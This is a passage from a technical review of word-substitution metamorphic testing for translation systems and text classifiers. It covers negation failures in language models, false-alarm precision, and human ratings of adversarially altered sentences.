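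*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the problem persists in six open-weight models. It tested them on 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same prompt without "not". The models scored the right answer above one wrong alternative for 92–97% of the positive prompts but only 45–58% of the negative ones, about the rate expected by chance. Yet adding "not" moved the scores in the right direction in 95–98% of pairs.

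Zhou and colleagues traced the failures on negative prompts to late layers of the network that promote words associated with the subject, such as "frog" after "amphibian". When they stopped those layers from bringing in information from earlier words, accuracy on these prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% for one model, Llama 3.1. The networks process the negation, but a stronger association often outweighs it.

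Commercial models have the same weakness. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that knows the capital of Spain will still answer "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" Across eight models, 37–71% of correct answers stayed the same after the question was negated. The figure was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The open-weight models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. Some of this repetition may occur because the questions are odd, since a model could be answering as if "not" were a typing error.

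These tests cover answers and sentence endings, so they are only indirect evidence about replacement words. They suggest that testers should be wary of seed sentences with a negation, even when the generator is recent. The problem with masked words is different, because a large language model that rewrites a whole sentence has the original word in its input.

### How invalid tests affect precision

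A tester can work out how much damage invalid tests do from three quantities. Let $v$ be the share of tests that are valid, $e$ the rate at which valid tests expose a real fault, and $a$ the rate at which invalid tests raise an alarm. Out of $N$ tests, $vN$ are valid, and they give $veN$ reports of real faults. The other $(1-v)N$ are invalid, and they give $(1-v)aN$ false alarms. In the formula for precision, $N$ cancels out:

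$$\text{precision} = \frac{ve}{ve + (1-v)a}$$

The formula assumes that, on valid tests, the oracle reports every real fault and nothing else. It also counts every alarm from an invalid test as false. The illustrative figures below are for 1,000 tests.

| Valid share, *v* | Fault rate, *e* | Alarm rate on invalid tests, *a* | Real faults reported | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
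| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 50 | 200 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 18 | 40 | 31% |

Between the first row and the second, the generator improves and precision more than triples. Between the second and the third, only the system under test improves, and precision falls by more than half because there are fewer real faults to find but just as many bad tests.

When the system under test improves, there is no reason to expect $a$ to fall as well. If "good" has been replaced by "bad" but the expected label is still positive, a better classifier is more likely to output "negative" and set off a false alarm. For a perfect classifier, every alarm would be false. The generator may therefore need to produce a smaller share of invalid tests as the system improves. Bringing precision in the third row back up to 69% would require cutting that share from 10% to about 2%.

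Mistakes by the oracle limit how much a better generator can improve precision. Suppose that, in the third row, the comparison of outputs also wrongly flags 1% of the valid tests on which the system behaved correctly. Precision drops from 31% to 27%. Even if every test were valid, with this error rate there would be about 10 false alarms and 20 real faults, so precision would be only 67%.

The formula also shows why a tester can't judge a generator from its alarms alone. In the first row, half of the tests are invalid, but they cause 80% of the alarms. In the third row, 10% of the tests are invalid, but they cause 69% of the alarms. Whenever invalid tests are more likely than valid ones to raise an alarm, they make up a larger share of the alarms than of all tests.

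Huang and colleagues generated 8,000 tests, 3,262 of which reported a fault. They asked people to rate 500 of these reports, and the ratings showed that 44% were false alarms. If the same share held for all 3,262 reports, false alarms would make up about 18% of the 8,000 tests. The share of tests with a wrong expected label must be at least that high, since some of them will have raised no alarm. It would exceed 44% only if tests with a wrong expected label raised alarms less often than the other tests.

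## Tests run on deployed translation systems

From 2019 onwards, several groups of software engineers built word-substitution tools for machine translation and ran them mainly on Google Translate and Bing Microsoft Translator. Outsiders can't inspect these systems, so the tools use only the input sentences and their translations. The tools differ in how they choose the new word and how they compare the translations of the original and altered sentences, and either step can cause a false alarm.

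### Word pairs from fixed vectors

TransRepair, a tool by Sun and colleagues, generates its tests from a list of 131,933 word pairs instead of a masked language model. It replaces a word with the other word in its pair and expects the rest of the translation to stay the same. In one example, Google Translate correctly translated "Men do good research in computer science" into Chinese, but when "women" replaced "men", the Chinese meant that women do a lot of research.

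The seeds were 2,001 sentences of news commentary. The word list produced 21,960 candidate follow-up sentences, and the part-of-speech check discarded 17,268 (79%). The remaining 4,692 came from 1,323 seeds, so a third of the seeds produced no tests.

Two of the paper's authors then read 400 of the remaining sentences and judged 397 valid, which gives the 99% figure. Two of the three failures were "a sort spirit" (from "a kind spirit") and "a good shame" (from "a great shame"). The third changed "Two" to "Six" in "Two earthquakes with magnitude 4.4 and 4.5 respectively". The 99% covers only sentences that passed the filter, which had removed most of what the word list produced.

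Comparing the translations takes some care, because the translation of the replaced word ought to change. TransRepair finds the stretches where the two translations differ, deletes up to one stretch from each, and keeps the highest similarity score that any such deletion gives. One of its four similarity scores is

$$M_{\text{LCS}} = \frac{\text{len}(\text{LCS}(t_1, t_2))}{\max(\text{len}(t_1), \text{len}(t_2))}$$

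where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the two texts and LCS is the longest sequence of characters that appears in both in the same order. Identical texts score 1. Sun and colleagues labelled 100 translations by hand to choose a limit, and settled on 0.963 for this score. At that limit, one leftover difference in a 20-character sentence is enough to trigger a report.

The comparison was checked on 298 pairs of translations from Google Translate, of which 107 (36%) were judged inconsistent by hand. The program reported 113 pairs as inconsistent, including 91 of those 107, so its precision was 81% and it missed 16. Some false reports came from synonyms, such as two Chinese phrases that both mean "not yet" but look nothing alike.

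This 81% measures only the comparison of outputs. The inspectors judged whether the two translations agreed with each other and counted a difference in tone alone as an inconsistency, so a pair can be inconsistent even when both translations are acceptable.

### Comparing the structure of translations

He and colleagues call their method structure-invariant testing (SIT). It uses BERT to replace nouns and adjectives, as described earlier. He and colleagues took 200 seed sentences of at most 35 words from recent CNN articles, half about politics and half about business.

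SIT compares grammar because a correct translation can move words around. "On Friday, we went to the movies" and "We went to the movies on Friday" look different character by character, but the words relate to each other in the same way. A parser labels these relations in each translation, for example which noun is the subject of a verb and which adjective describes a noun. SIT then counts how often each type of relation occurs and adds up the differences:

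$$d = \sum_{r} |n_r(t_1) - n_r(t_2)|$$

Here $n_r(t)$ is the number of relations of type $r$ in translation $t$. If one translation has three adjectives describing nouns, the other has one, and all other counts match, $d$ is 2. SIT reports a seed sentence if $d$ is above the threshold for any follow-up, and it lists the follow-ups that differ most.

For translation into Chinese, SIT reported 92 seed sentences for Google Translate and 100 for Bing. Of these reports, He and colleagues confirmed 64 and 70 respectively, a precision of about 70% for each system. In one case, Google correctly translated "they remain bastions of privilege", but after BERT changed "bastions" to "prisoners", Google's Chinese translation meant "prisoners' privilege".

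Even an implausible follow-up sentence can expose a real fault. One such sentence says that Michael Cohen pleaded guilty to "lying to Congress in a case brought by Mueller's website". Websites don't bring criminal cases, but Bing's translation was still wrong because it left out "to Congress".

He and colleagues also tried two simpler comparisons on the same follow-up sentences. Comparing the raw characters gave a precision of 55.0% for Google and 58.8% for Bing. Comparing the counts of each phrase type, such as noun phrases, gave 61.3% and 67.0%. For Google, switching from raw characters to their more complex comparison raised precision by more than 14 percentage points, with no change to the generator.

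SIT's precision on Bing was 70% at a threshold of 4 and 86% at 15, but it reported fewer faults at the higher threshold. He et al. note that a tester can make up for this by running more sentences, since news text is plentiful. But a high threshold favours faults that disrupt the translation's grammar, so SIT may miss a wrong noun that leaves the grammar intact.

The 70% is also generous, because He and colleagues counted a report as correct if the translation of the seed sentence was wrong. Among the reports for Google, they found 55 distinct errors in the seed translations. The most different follow-up sentences added 45 errors that the seed translations did not have. Someone reading Google's translations of randomly chosen seed sentences would have found some of the 55 without any substitution.

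### Three causes of false alarms in SIT

He and colleagues trace SIT's false alarms to three main causes:

- BERT sometimes produces a strange sentence. From "on the way", it can produce "on the fact", which naturally has a very different Chinese translation. The part-of-speech check accepts the change because "way" and "fact" are both nouns.
- The parser sometimes gets the structure of a translation wrong, so two translations with the same structure appear to differ.
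- A sentence can have several correct translations with different structures. "10 years from now" and "after 10 years" mean the same thing.

The false alarms came from the language model, the parser and ordinary variation in translation. A better language model would reduce only the first kind. We don't know how the 30% of reports that were false alarms divide among the three causes, because He and colleagues didn't count them by cause. They do say that using BERT, the best masked language model available to them, helped reduce the first kind.

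### Expecting the translation to change

PatInv, a tool by Gupta and colleagues, changes the meaning of a sentence and reports a fault only if the translation stays the same character for character. This comparison doesn't require parsing the translations, so any false alarm must come from the changed sentence or from a wrong assumption about its meaning.

PatInv started from the same 200 CNN sentences as SIT. BERT replaced verbs, adverbs and possessive pronouns as well as nouns and adjectives, producing 31,766 sentences, including the original 200. PatInv then used two online dictionaries to discard sentences in which the new word was a synonym of the old one. It also discarded sentences whose grammatical structure had changed, which left 24,243. In one of them, "The South has emerged as a hub of new auto manufacturing" had become "The South has died as a hub". The Chinese translation didn't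 change, and it was wrong for both sentences.

Gupta and colleagues translated the sentences into Hindi and Chinese with both Google and Bing. Out of roughly 96,000 tests, about 800 raised an alarm, and 452 of those were correct, a precision of 56.6%. An earlier version of the tool had managed 45.3% on Google Translate. The follow-up sentences were the same for every translator and language, but the precision varied widely:

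| Translator and language | Reports | Correct reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Hindi | 131 | 84 | 64% |
| Google, Chinese | 303 | 182 | 60% |
| Bing, Chinese | 338 | 183 | 54% |
| Bing, Hindi | 27 | 3 | 11% |

Bing's Hindi translations rarely stayed the same when the meaning changed, so there were few real faults of this kind to find. The tests still raised 24 false alarms, which made up nearly all of the reports. As the precision formula predicts, a tool's reports can go from mostly right to mostly wrong without any change in its generator.

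A test can also raise a false alarm when the system produces a sensible translation despite a bad substitution. In a sentence about the key to accepting praise at work, BERT changed "to show you received it" to "to take you received it". Google's Hindi translations of both versions meant that the key is to receive the praise and appreciate it. In another sentence, BERT changed "this would take us closer to our goal" to "this would allow us closer to our goal". The new wording is clumsy but means much the same thing, so the unchanged translation was fine.

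PatInv has an optional filter that compares vectors of the original and follow-up sentences and discards the follow-up if their meanings are too similar. On the politics sentences that Google translated into Chinese, the strictest published setting raised precision from 57.9% to 75.0% but cut the number of correct reports from 92 to 3. On Bing's translations of the business sentences, precision rose, fell and rose again as the filter became stricter. An ungrammatical follow-up may pass the filter because it isn't similar to the original.

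The similarity filter also removes good tests. Replacing "show" with "think" in "The key to accepting praise at work is to show you received it" changes the meaning, but the two full sentences had a similarity of 0.993, because changing one word in a long sentence changes its vector very little.

### Three tools on the same sentences

Gupta and colleagues also ran SIT and TransRepair on the 200 CNN sentences, translating them into Chinese with both Google and Bing. They wrote their own version of TransRepair because Sun and colleagues hadn't released the code. With the published minimum similarity of 0.9, they got only about a hundredth of the published number of word pairs, so they lowered the minimum to 0.8. The 99% validity figure may not hold for this version.

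The table adds up their results for the two translators and the two subjects.

| Tool | Reports | Correct reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransRepair, rewritten | 180 | 113 | 63% |
| SIT | 205 | 135 | 66% |
| PatInv, no optional filter | 641 | 365 | 57% |
| PatInv, similarity limit 0.99 | 371 | 240 | 65% |

The choice of generator does not seem to dominate precision, since the tools that use BERT (SIT and PatInv) are not clearly more precise than TransRepair, which uses fixed vectors. SIT is three points ahead of TransRepair, and PatInv without its optional filter is behind both. The tools also differ in their relations, filters and comparisons, so this is weak evidence about BERT itself, but it makes a large advantage in precision unlikely.

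The number of tests differs more clearly. TransRepair generated 405 sentences, SIT 4,025 and PatInv 31,766. BERT can generate a word for almost any position in any sentence, whereas a list of word pairs doesn't cover most words.

### Choosing the replacement and the position

The team behind TransRepair later built CAT. SIT uses BERT to find words that are likely in the gap, while CAT also uses it to compare each candidate with the original word in the sentence and looks for one with a similar meaning there. The CAT paper reports that the tool found 129% more translation bugs than TransRepair in Google Translate and an open translation model. That increase does not show that a larger share of CAT's reports were correct.

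Replacing a word with one of similar meaning doesn't necessarily make a productive test. *Towards effectively testing machine translation systems from white-box perspectives* (Shao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about something that "nearly collapsed eight years ago" and needed a bailout. CAT replaced "eight" with "three", "five", "ten" and "two", which had little effect on the rest of the translation. Replacing "ago" with "back" changed it considerably.

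Shao and colleagues describe the search for a test as an optimisation problem:

$$\text{maximise } \text{Sim}(x_{\text{new}}, x_{\text{orig}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Dist}(F(x_{\text{new}}), F(x_{\text{orig}})) > \xi$$

The goal is to find the new sentence $x_{\text{new}}$ most similar to the seed sentence $x_{\text{orig}}$, provided that the distance between their translations $F$ is more than a threshold $\xi$. The formula does not require the new sentence to be good English or the translation to be wrong, so the similarity score and the threshold have to serve as proxies for both.

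They propose two ways to choose the position. The first picks the source words whose numerical representations, when changed slightly, change the translator's loss the most. The second finds the output word to which the translator gave the lowest probability, then picks the source word that received the most weight when the translator produced it. In the example, the Chinese for "years ago" had the lowest probability, so the method picked "ago".

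Shao and colleagues chose a position, then applied the replacement rules of TransRepair, CAT or SIT, so comparing their methods with those tools mostly isolates the effect of how the position is chosen. Both methods found more bugs than the original tools for the same number of tests on news commentary and the 200 CNN sentences. Nouns and short sentences were especially likely to expose bugs.

Both methods need access to the translator's internals, so Shao and colleagues tested an open model. An outside tester couldn't use either method on Google Translate. Like other searches guided by the system under test, both methods may also favour words that are hard to replace well.

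### Comparing translations piece by piece

In *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation*, Xie, Jin and colleagues (2023) kept the tests of five existing tools, including SIT, CAT and PatInv, and replaced only the comparison of outputs. They objected that SIT and CAT reduce two whole translations to a single score. In one SIT test, BERT changed "treasure" to "interior" in a sentence that also contained the words "taking down listing". Google translated those unchanged words as "removed from shelves" in one sentence and "delete list" in the other, and one translation had an extra "the U.S." But the overall grammatical distance between the translations stayed below the threshold, so SIT reported no error.

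Xie and colleagues instead link each group of related input words, which they call a *word closure*, to the matching pieces of the two translations. Their program then compares the meanings of those pieces, so it can detect that "removed from shelves" and "delete list" differ, and it can accept synonyms.

They measured the result with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ with recall $R$, the share of real violations that the tool reports:

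$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The new comparison raised F1 by an average of 29.9% across three translators. The follow-up sentences were the same, so all of the gain came from the comparison.

Their breakdown of the old tools' mistakes on Google's English-to-Chinese translations fills in some of what He and colleagues left uncounted. Comparing whole sentences at once contributed to 48.0% of SIT's false alarms and 40.6% of CAT's. Failing to recognise synonyms contributed to 72.5% of CAT's. (The two figures for CAT add up to more than 100% because a false alarm can have two causes.)

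The other 52% of SIT's false alarms can't be attributed to BERT, because Xie and colleagues count a report as a false alarm only if the two translations did satisfy the expected relation. When BERT produces "on the fact" and Google translates it faithfully, the translations differ in structure, so the report isn't a false alarm even though the translator did nothing wrong. The figures therefore mainly measure errors in the comparison and provide very little information about the generator.

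### Faults that the tests miss

At the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, the Norwegian team's chefs used Google Translate to help order 1,500 eggs and received 15,000. Gupta and colleagues note that PatInv could in theory catch this error by replacing "1500" with "15000" and finding that the Korean translation stayed the same. But this works only if BERT suggests "15000" as a replacement, and it might not. The language model therefore affects which faults a tool can find as well as how many false alarms it raises.

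The relation that a test checks also limits which errors it can find. If a translator leaves the same phrase out of both sentences, the two translations have the same structure and SIT reports no error. PatInv can catch that omission if the replaced word is in the missing phrase, because changing a word that the translator leaves out won't change the translation. But PatInv reports only translations that stay the same. Xie and colleagues attribute every violation that it missed in Google's English-to-Chinese translations to errors in words that the test had not replaced.

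The overlap between tools gives a rough idea of how much each one misses. PatInv found 213 faulty Chinese translations by Google, and SIT and TransRepair together found only 18 of them. For Bing, they found 18 of PatInv's 218. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because many of these errors are in follow-up sentences that the other tools never generated. Still, a tester who ran only SIT and fixed everything it reported would have left most of the faults that PatInv found.

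*Towards General Error Diagnosis via Behavioral Testing in Machine Translation* (2023) objects more broadly that tools of this kind can diagnose errors only in sentences with a single edited noun or adjective. This is slightly unfair to PatInv, which also replaces verbs and adverbs, but one-word changes cover only a small part of what users type. The paper proposes generating test sentences together with their translations.

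### Who decided that the faults were real

The people who built the tools also judged the reports. Pinjia He and colleagues inspected SIT's reports together. For PatInv, two of its four authors inspected each report separately and then discussed it until they agreed. Those four authors include all three of SIT's designers. Sun and colleagues measured how often their two inspectors agreed about the consistency of Google's translations, and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This shows that the two inspectors applied the same standard, but not that users of the translator would apply it too.

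Later changes to the translation systems provide some outside evidence that the reported errors were real. After He and colleagues released their results in July 2019, they noticed that some of the errors had disappeared. *Automated Testing for Machine Translation via Constituency Invariance*, by Ji, Feng and Liu, gives figures for a tool that inserts phrases instead of swapping words. From 600 seed sentences, the tool found between 1,590 and 2,212 errors in each of three translators, at about 77% precision. By the time Ji, Feng and Liu submitted the paper, Google had fixed 15.4% of the errors they had reported, Bing 32.0%, and the Chinese service Youdao 14.3%. These percentages are a poor measure of precision, because some errors may have disappeared in routine updates and those that remain may still be real. But the errors were in live products, and many of them are obvious to anyone who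 reads both languages.

The figures for SIT, TransRepair and PatInv come from online services as they stood in 2019 and 2020, and the services have been updated since. If today's translators make fewer mistakes on short news sentences, the tests' precision may now be much lower, as it was for Bing's Hindi. A tester who runs SIT on a current translator, including a large language model used for translation, can't assume that 70% of SIT's reports will be correct.

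## Human ratings of generated sentences

The developers of the translation tools judged the tools' reports themselves. For classifiers, several groups have paid outsiders to read the altered sentences, who found far more bad tests than the methods' designers had suggested. The figures vary widely, mainly because the groups asked different questions about different sets of tests.

### The AEON ratings

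Huang and colleagues tested five public classifiers based on BERT. Two label reviews as positive or negative, two decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and one decides whether two questions mean the same thing. For each classifier, four generation methods each altered 400 seed texts. This gave 8,000 tests, of which 3,262 reported a fault.

Huang and colleagues picked 100 of these reports at random for each classifier and recruited 150 native English speakers with university degrees to rate them. Three people read each test. They scored from 1 to 5 how close the altered text was in meaning to the original and how natural it sounded. They also chose a label for the text, as the classifier had, and said how hard it was to choose. The report counted as a false alarm if most of them chose a different label from the expected one.

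By these ratings, 44% of the 500 reports were false alarms. Across all 500, the altered text had a different meaning in 71% and was unnatural in 57%. It had neither defect in 15%, so it had both in 43%. At least 27% of the texts changed in meaning but kept their label, even if every false alarm involved a change of meaning.

Huang and colleagues mistakenly write that only 1,435 of the 8,000 tests triggered software errors. That number is 44% of the 3,262 reports, so it is the estimated number of false alarms. The estimated number of real faults is the other 1,827, or about 23% of all the tests. Both estimates are rough, because the sample included 100 reports for each classifier regardless of how many it had produced.

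The 44% may also be slightly too high. Because there are three possible labels, a classifier can be wrong even when the raters disagree with the expected label. In the example about British and Welsh action, the expected label was "contradiction", but most readers of the altered pair would probably choose "neither". A classifier that answered that the second sentence follows from the first would be wrong by either standard, but the report would still count as a false alarm under the counting rule.

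In 66 tests, the raters chose a new label but also gave a high score for sameness of meaning, which makes little sense. Two experienced annotators judged these tests again, along with 21 that the raters had found difficult or had given three different labels. After that, agreement on the labels was substantial, with a kappa of 0.76.

Only one of the four methods, BAE, gets its words from a masked language model. The other three are a genetic algorithm, which takes words with similar fixed vectors; PSO, which takes words from a knowledge graph; and CheckList, which applies simple rules such as changing a name or expanding a contraction. The AEON paper doesn't break the ratings down by method, so its 44% false-alarm rate covers all four methods together, not language models alone.

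### Ratings by method

Two other studies give results by method. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran four methods against BERT classifiers for news topics and Yelp reviews. They showed crowd workers 100 replacements from each method, each in an 11-word stretch of text with the changed word highlighted. Five workers rated each replacement from 1 to 7 on how much they agreed that it preserved the meaning, with 5 standing for "somewhat agree".

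*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a survey of 378 adults about nine methods of altering text. The participants labelled short reviews as positive or negative and said whether they thought a person had written each one or a computer had altered it. They also saw unaltered reviews, as a baseline.

The table's column on meaning gives the share of replacements that scored above 5 in the study by Hauser and colleagues. The other two columns of figures come from Dyrmishi and colleagues.

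| Method | Source of new words | Meaning kept | Label kept | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | fixed vectors | 24% | 86% | 62% |
| PWWS | synonym dictionary | 13% | 75% | 66% |
| BERT-Attack | masked language model | 7% | 71% | 64% |
| BAE | masked language model | 3% | 55% | 51% |
| CLARE | masked language model | not rated | 55% | 56% |
| PSO | knowledge graph | not rated | 64% | 69% |
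| Genetic algorithm | fixed vectors | not rated | 84% | 47% |
| Unaltered reviews | | | 89% | 21% |

The four methods that appear in both studies rank in the same order, although the raters answered different questions. The three methods that use a masked language model do badly on meaning and labels. On average, they kept the label 61% of the time, compared with 80% for the other six methods in the survey. BAE and CLARE did little better than the 50% expected by chance with two possible labels.

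But the sentences from BAE and CLARE looked comparatively natural. Of the nine methods, raters found only the genetic algorithm's sentences less suspicious. This is to be expected from a generator that has learned which words fit a gap but isn't given the original word.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language model, because the methods also have different filters. TextFooler also has an advantage unrelated to how it searches, because it uses word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and push opposites apart.

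BAE's texts lost their label 45% of the time, but participants also disagreed with the official label on 11% of the unaltered reviews, so a fairer estimate of BAE's effect is about 33 percentage points. Huang and colleagues report no such baseline, so part of their 44% may be ordinary disagreement about labels.

The survey covers three of the four AEON methods. In it, 45% of texts lost their label with BAE, 37% with PSO and 16% with the genetic algorithm. The AEON figure could therefore be an average of very different rates, and testers should probably expect a worse rate with BAE than with the genetic algorithm.

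### From single words to whole texts

Hauser and colleagues are best known for a more dramatic figure, that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. No one rated those attacks as a whole. The figure is an extrapolation from the ratings of single replacements. If a share $q$ of a method's replacements are good, and the method changes $i$ words in a share $p(i)$ of its texts, then the estimated share of texts with only good replacements is

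$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_{i} p(i)\, q^{\,i}$$

For TextFooler, $q$ is 0.24. A text with one replacement has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two has a 5.8% chance, and a text with three has a 1.4% chance. Averaging over the number of words TextFooler changed in each text gives an estimate of about 4%. For BAE, $q$ is 0.03, so even a text with one replacement has only a 3% chance of being valid, and the overall estimate is about 1%.

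The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate generous, since readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes even when each change is fine by itself. But the estimate could also be too low if some texts are easier to reword than others, because good replacements would then cluster in those texts, and more texts would contain only good replacements than the formula implies.

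Dictionaries have a similar problem. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, and Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 of its replacements against WordNet's list of senses, without human raters. Only 20.2% of the new words were synonyms in the sense the text required, and 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense. In one news story, "a scientist who analyzed his blood" became "a scientist who analyzed his lineage". The 20.2% is not far from the 13% of PWWS replacements that the crowd workers accepted, and it suggests that much of the problem comes from ignoring context.

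### Same meaning or same label

According to the ratings, BAE keeps the meaning 3% of the time and the label 55% of the time. Both can be true because a review can change in meaning and still be positive, as in the review where the writer watched the film at the cinema instead of at home.

A tester who mistakes the 96–99% estimate for the false-alarm rate of tests that expect the same label will therefore throw away many real faults. The ratings of meaning are the better guide for tests that need a true paraphrase, such as those that compare two questions.

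Ratings of TextFooler's output depend heavily on which question people are asked. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?* and said that it preserves meaning, grammar and the label that people would choose. The claim about meaning does not hold up, but the claim about labels holds up fairly well, since the 86% in the survey was not significantly different from the 89% for unaltered reviews.

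Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tested that claim on film and restaurant reviews. For each pair of texts, they collected ten answers on whether the changes preserved the original meaning. They had proposed 4, or "agree", on a scale from 1 to 5 as the minimum for an acceptable text. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, closest to "not sure", and those from an earlier genetic algorithm averaged 2.70. Neither method uses a masked language model to propose words.

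The wording of the question also affects the answers. Morris and colleagues warn against a ready-made questionnaire on Amazon's crowdsourcing site that asks how "similar" two texts are, because two long texts that differ by one word look similar even if that word reverses the meaning. In a first trial by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence, which is much the same mistake a masked language model makes. The researchers then added a note explaining that the question was about meaning, not about whether both words fit the same context.

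### Which tests the raters saw

In all of these rating studies, people read only texts that had changed a classifier's answer. Bad tests are more common among these alarms than among all tests, so the ratings are a poor measure of how much of a generator's output is valid. The 99% validity figure for TransRepair came from sentences sampled whether or not they had raised an alarm. TransRepair also doesn't search for failures, as BAE, PSO and the genetic algorithm do, and the sentences were rated by TransRepair's designers. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap between 99% and the 56% of AEON reports that were not false alarms.

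Ratings collected by a method's own designers tend to be more favorable. Dyrmishi and colleagues counted three raters each in the BAE and BERT-Attack papers, five in the CLARE paper and two in the TextFooler paper. For *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack*, a more recent paper that builds on CLARE, volunteers labeled 200 altered news stories and 200 altered sentence pairs. Their labels matched the originals 77% and 84% of the time, respectively. Those rates are much higher than CLARE's 55%, but the tasks were different and the new method changed few words, about 6% in the news stories.

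Independent judges can be much harsher. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes one team's entry in a contest to fool text classifiers without changing the meaning of the text. Judges scoring by hand found that only 11% of the team's altered texts kept their meaning, far fewer than the automatic scores had indicated. They judged each text as a whole, so a change of meaning in one sentence could make a long text fail even if the rest was intact.

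In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used human ratings to build a set of difficult tests for five language tasks. They trained crowd workers on each task and admitted only those who got at least 85% of the practice questions right. Five workers then labelled each altered text. Wang and colleagues kept a text only if at least four workers gave it the original label.

They report that around 90% of the altered texts were invalid or ambiguous, but automatic checks had removed most of that 90% before people saw them. One check removed texts that fooled one model but not two others, and another removed texts with more than 15% of their words changed. Neither check shows that a text is invalid. Of the word-level changes that reached the workers, 53% to 71% were rejected, depending on the task. For BERT-Attack alone, the range was 52% to 83%.

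Even these rates include some perfectly good texts, because the rule is strict. On unaltered texts, the average worker was right between 80% and 89% of the time. If each of five workers is independently right 85% of the time, the chance that at least four are right is

$$5 \times 0.85^4 \times 0.15 + 0.85^5 \approx 0.84$$

so the rule would reject about 16% of unaltered texts.

But the strict rule catches a kind of bad test that a simple majority misses. The workers' agreement had a kappa of 0.74 for unaltered film reviews and 0.24 for the versions altered by BERT-Attack. Many of the altered reviews had no clear label, so a classifier could hardly be right or wrong about them. If two of three AEON raters agreed on such a text, it would still count as a real fault or a false alarm.

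Morris and colleagues tried to remove bad tests during the search by raising the minimum word and sentence similarity that TextFooler required to levels that people had judged acceptable, and by adding a grammar checker. The average rating for film-review sentences rose from 3.37 to 4.18, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. The stricter limits will also have blocked some valid tests, so the share of sentences with a valid successful attack may be higher than 10.6%. Some of the remaining faults are hard to dispute. For example, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed the classifier's answer from negative to positive.

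### When an odd sentence is still a fair test

Users write odd sentences too, so an unnatural test can reveal a real weakness. The share of reports that count as useful depends heavily on whether testers accept this argument. In the AEON ratings, 56% of the reports were not false alarms, but at most 15% were real faults in a text without defects. In at least 41%, then, the classifier mislabeled a text that was unnatural or had changed in meaning.

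Huang and colleagues would discard generated sentences that look unnatural, because they consider such sentences rare in practice. But people are not very good at recognising text that another person wrote. Participants in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues thought a computer had altered 21% of the unaltered reviews, and the figure was 19% in the study by Morris and colleagues. If a tester keeps only sentences that look natural to everyone, the tests will leave out some of what users type.

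An odd sentence is a fair test only if readers agree on the right answer. Misspelled sentences often meet this standard, and Wang and colleagues kept texts with typing errors when the workers agreed on the label. One method they used, TextBugger, makes changes such as "foolish" to "fo01ish". Workers rejected 22% to 54% of the TextBugger texts they read, a smaller share than for BERT-Attack on every task. A reader can usually work out what a misspelled word was meant to be, but if the generator substitutes a different, correctly spelled word, nothing shows the reader that it doesn't belong.

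Some substitutions that produce odd wording also destroy the meaning they were supposed to preserve. In an AEON example, PSO changed "a relationship that is worthy of our respect" to "a relationship that is costly of our respect". Huang and colleagues say that this confuses the reader and turns a positive sentence negative. A tester can learn very little about the classifier from a fault reported on that sentence, even if they tolerate bad English.

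The mistakes should also resemble those that users make. Morris and colleagues ran a grammar checker on 3,115 altered texts and their originals, and found that several types of error were at least ten times as common in the altered texts. Errors like "want to knew" appeared twice in the originals and 123 times after alteration. Some English learners write this way, so the tests might suit software with many such users. They would not reliably show how often a classifier fails on professionally edited news.

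Odd wording is a more realistic threat when the software has to resist deliberate evasion, since a spammer is willing to misspell a word to get past a filter. But Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that the message still has to work on its recipient. A phishing email in strange English may get past the filter but fail to fool anyone. Morris and colleagues mention illegal document sharing as a case where oddness wouldn't matter, because the readers know that someone has altered the file and don't mind.

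Strange sentences are less of a problem when testing translation. A translation system has to handle any text it is given, so a strange sentence, such as the one about Mueller's website, is a fair test as long as a bilingual reader can tell what the translation should be.

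## Automatic filters checked against human judgement

Huang and colleagues needed 150 people to rate 500 tests, which is impractical for a tester who generates thousands. Most testers rely on automatic filters, which discard a follow-up sentence when a rule or a score suggests it is invalid. A filter can pass an invalid test, which may then raise a false alarm, or discard a valid test that would have exposed a fault.

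### Part-of-speech checks and grammar checkers

A part-of-speech check looks only at the type of word, so it lets through "a plate in the road" and "bad" for "good".

A grammar-checking program checks the whole sentence. LanguageTool, a free proofreading program, has thousands of hand-written rules for English. It also uses statistics to find unusual word sequences, and a language model to find words that people often confuse. Morris and colleagues found that LanguageTool detected more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic algorithm's.

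Many bad tests contain no grammatical error, though. TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which is grammatical. The grammar checker added little to the stricter version of TextFooler that Morris and colleagues built. That version's attacks on film reviews succeeded 10.6% of the time with every limit in place, 11.6% without the grammar checker, 28.7% without the limit on sentence similarity, and 52.9% without the limit on word similarity.

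### Why whole-sentence similarity barely moves

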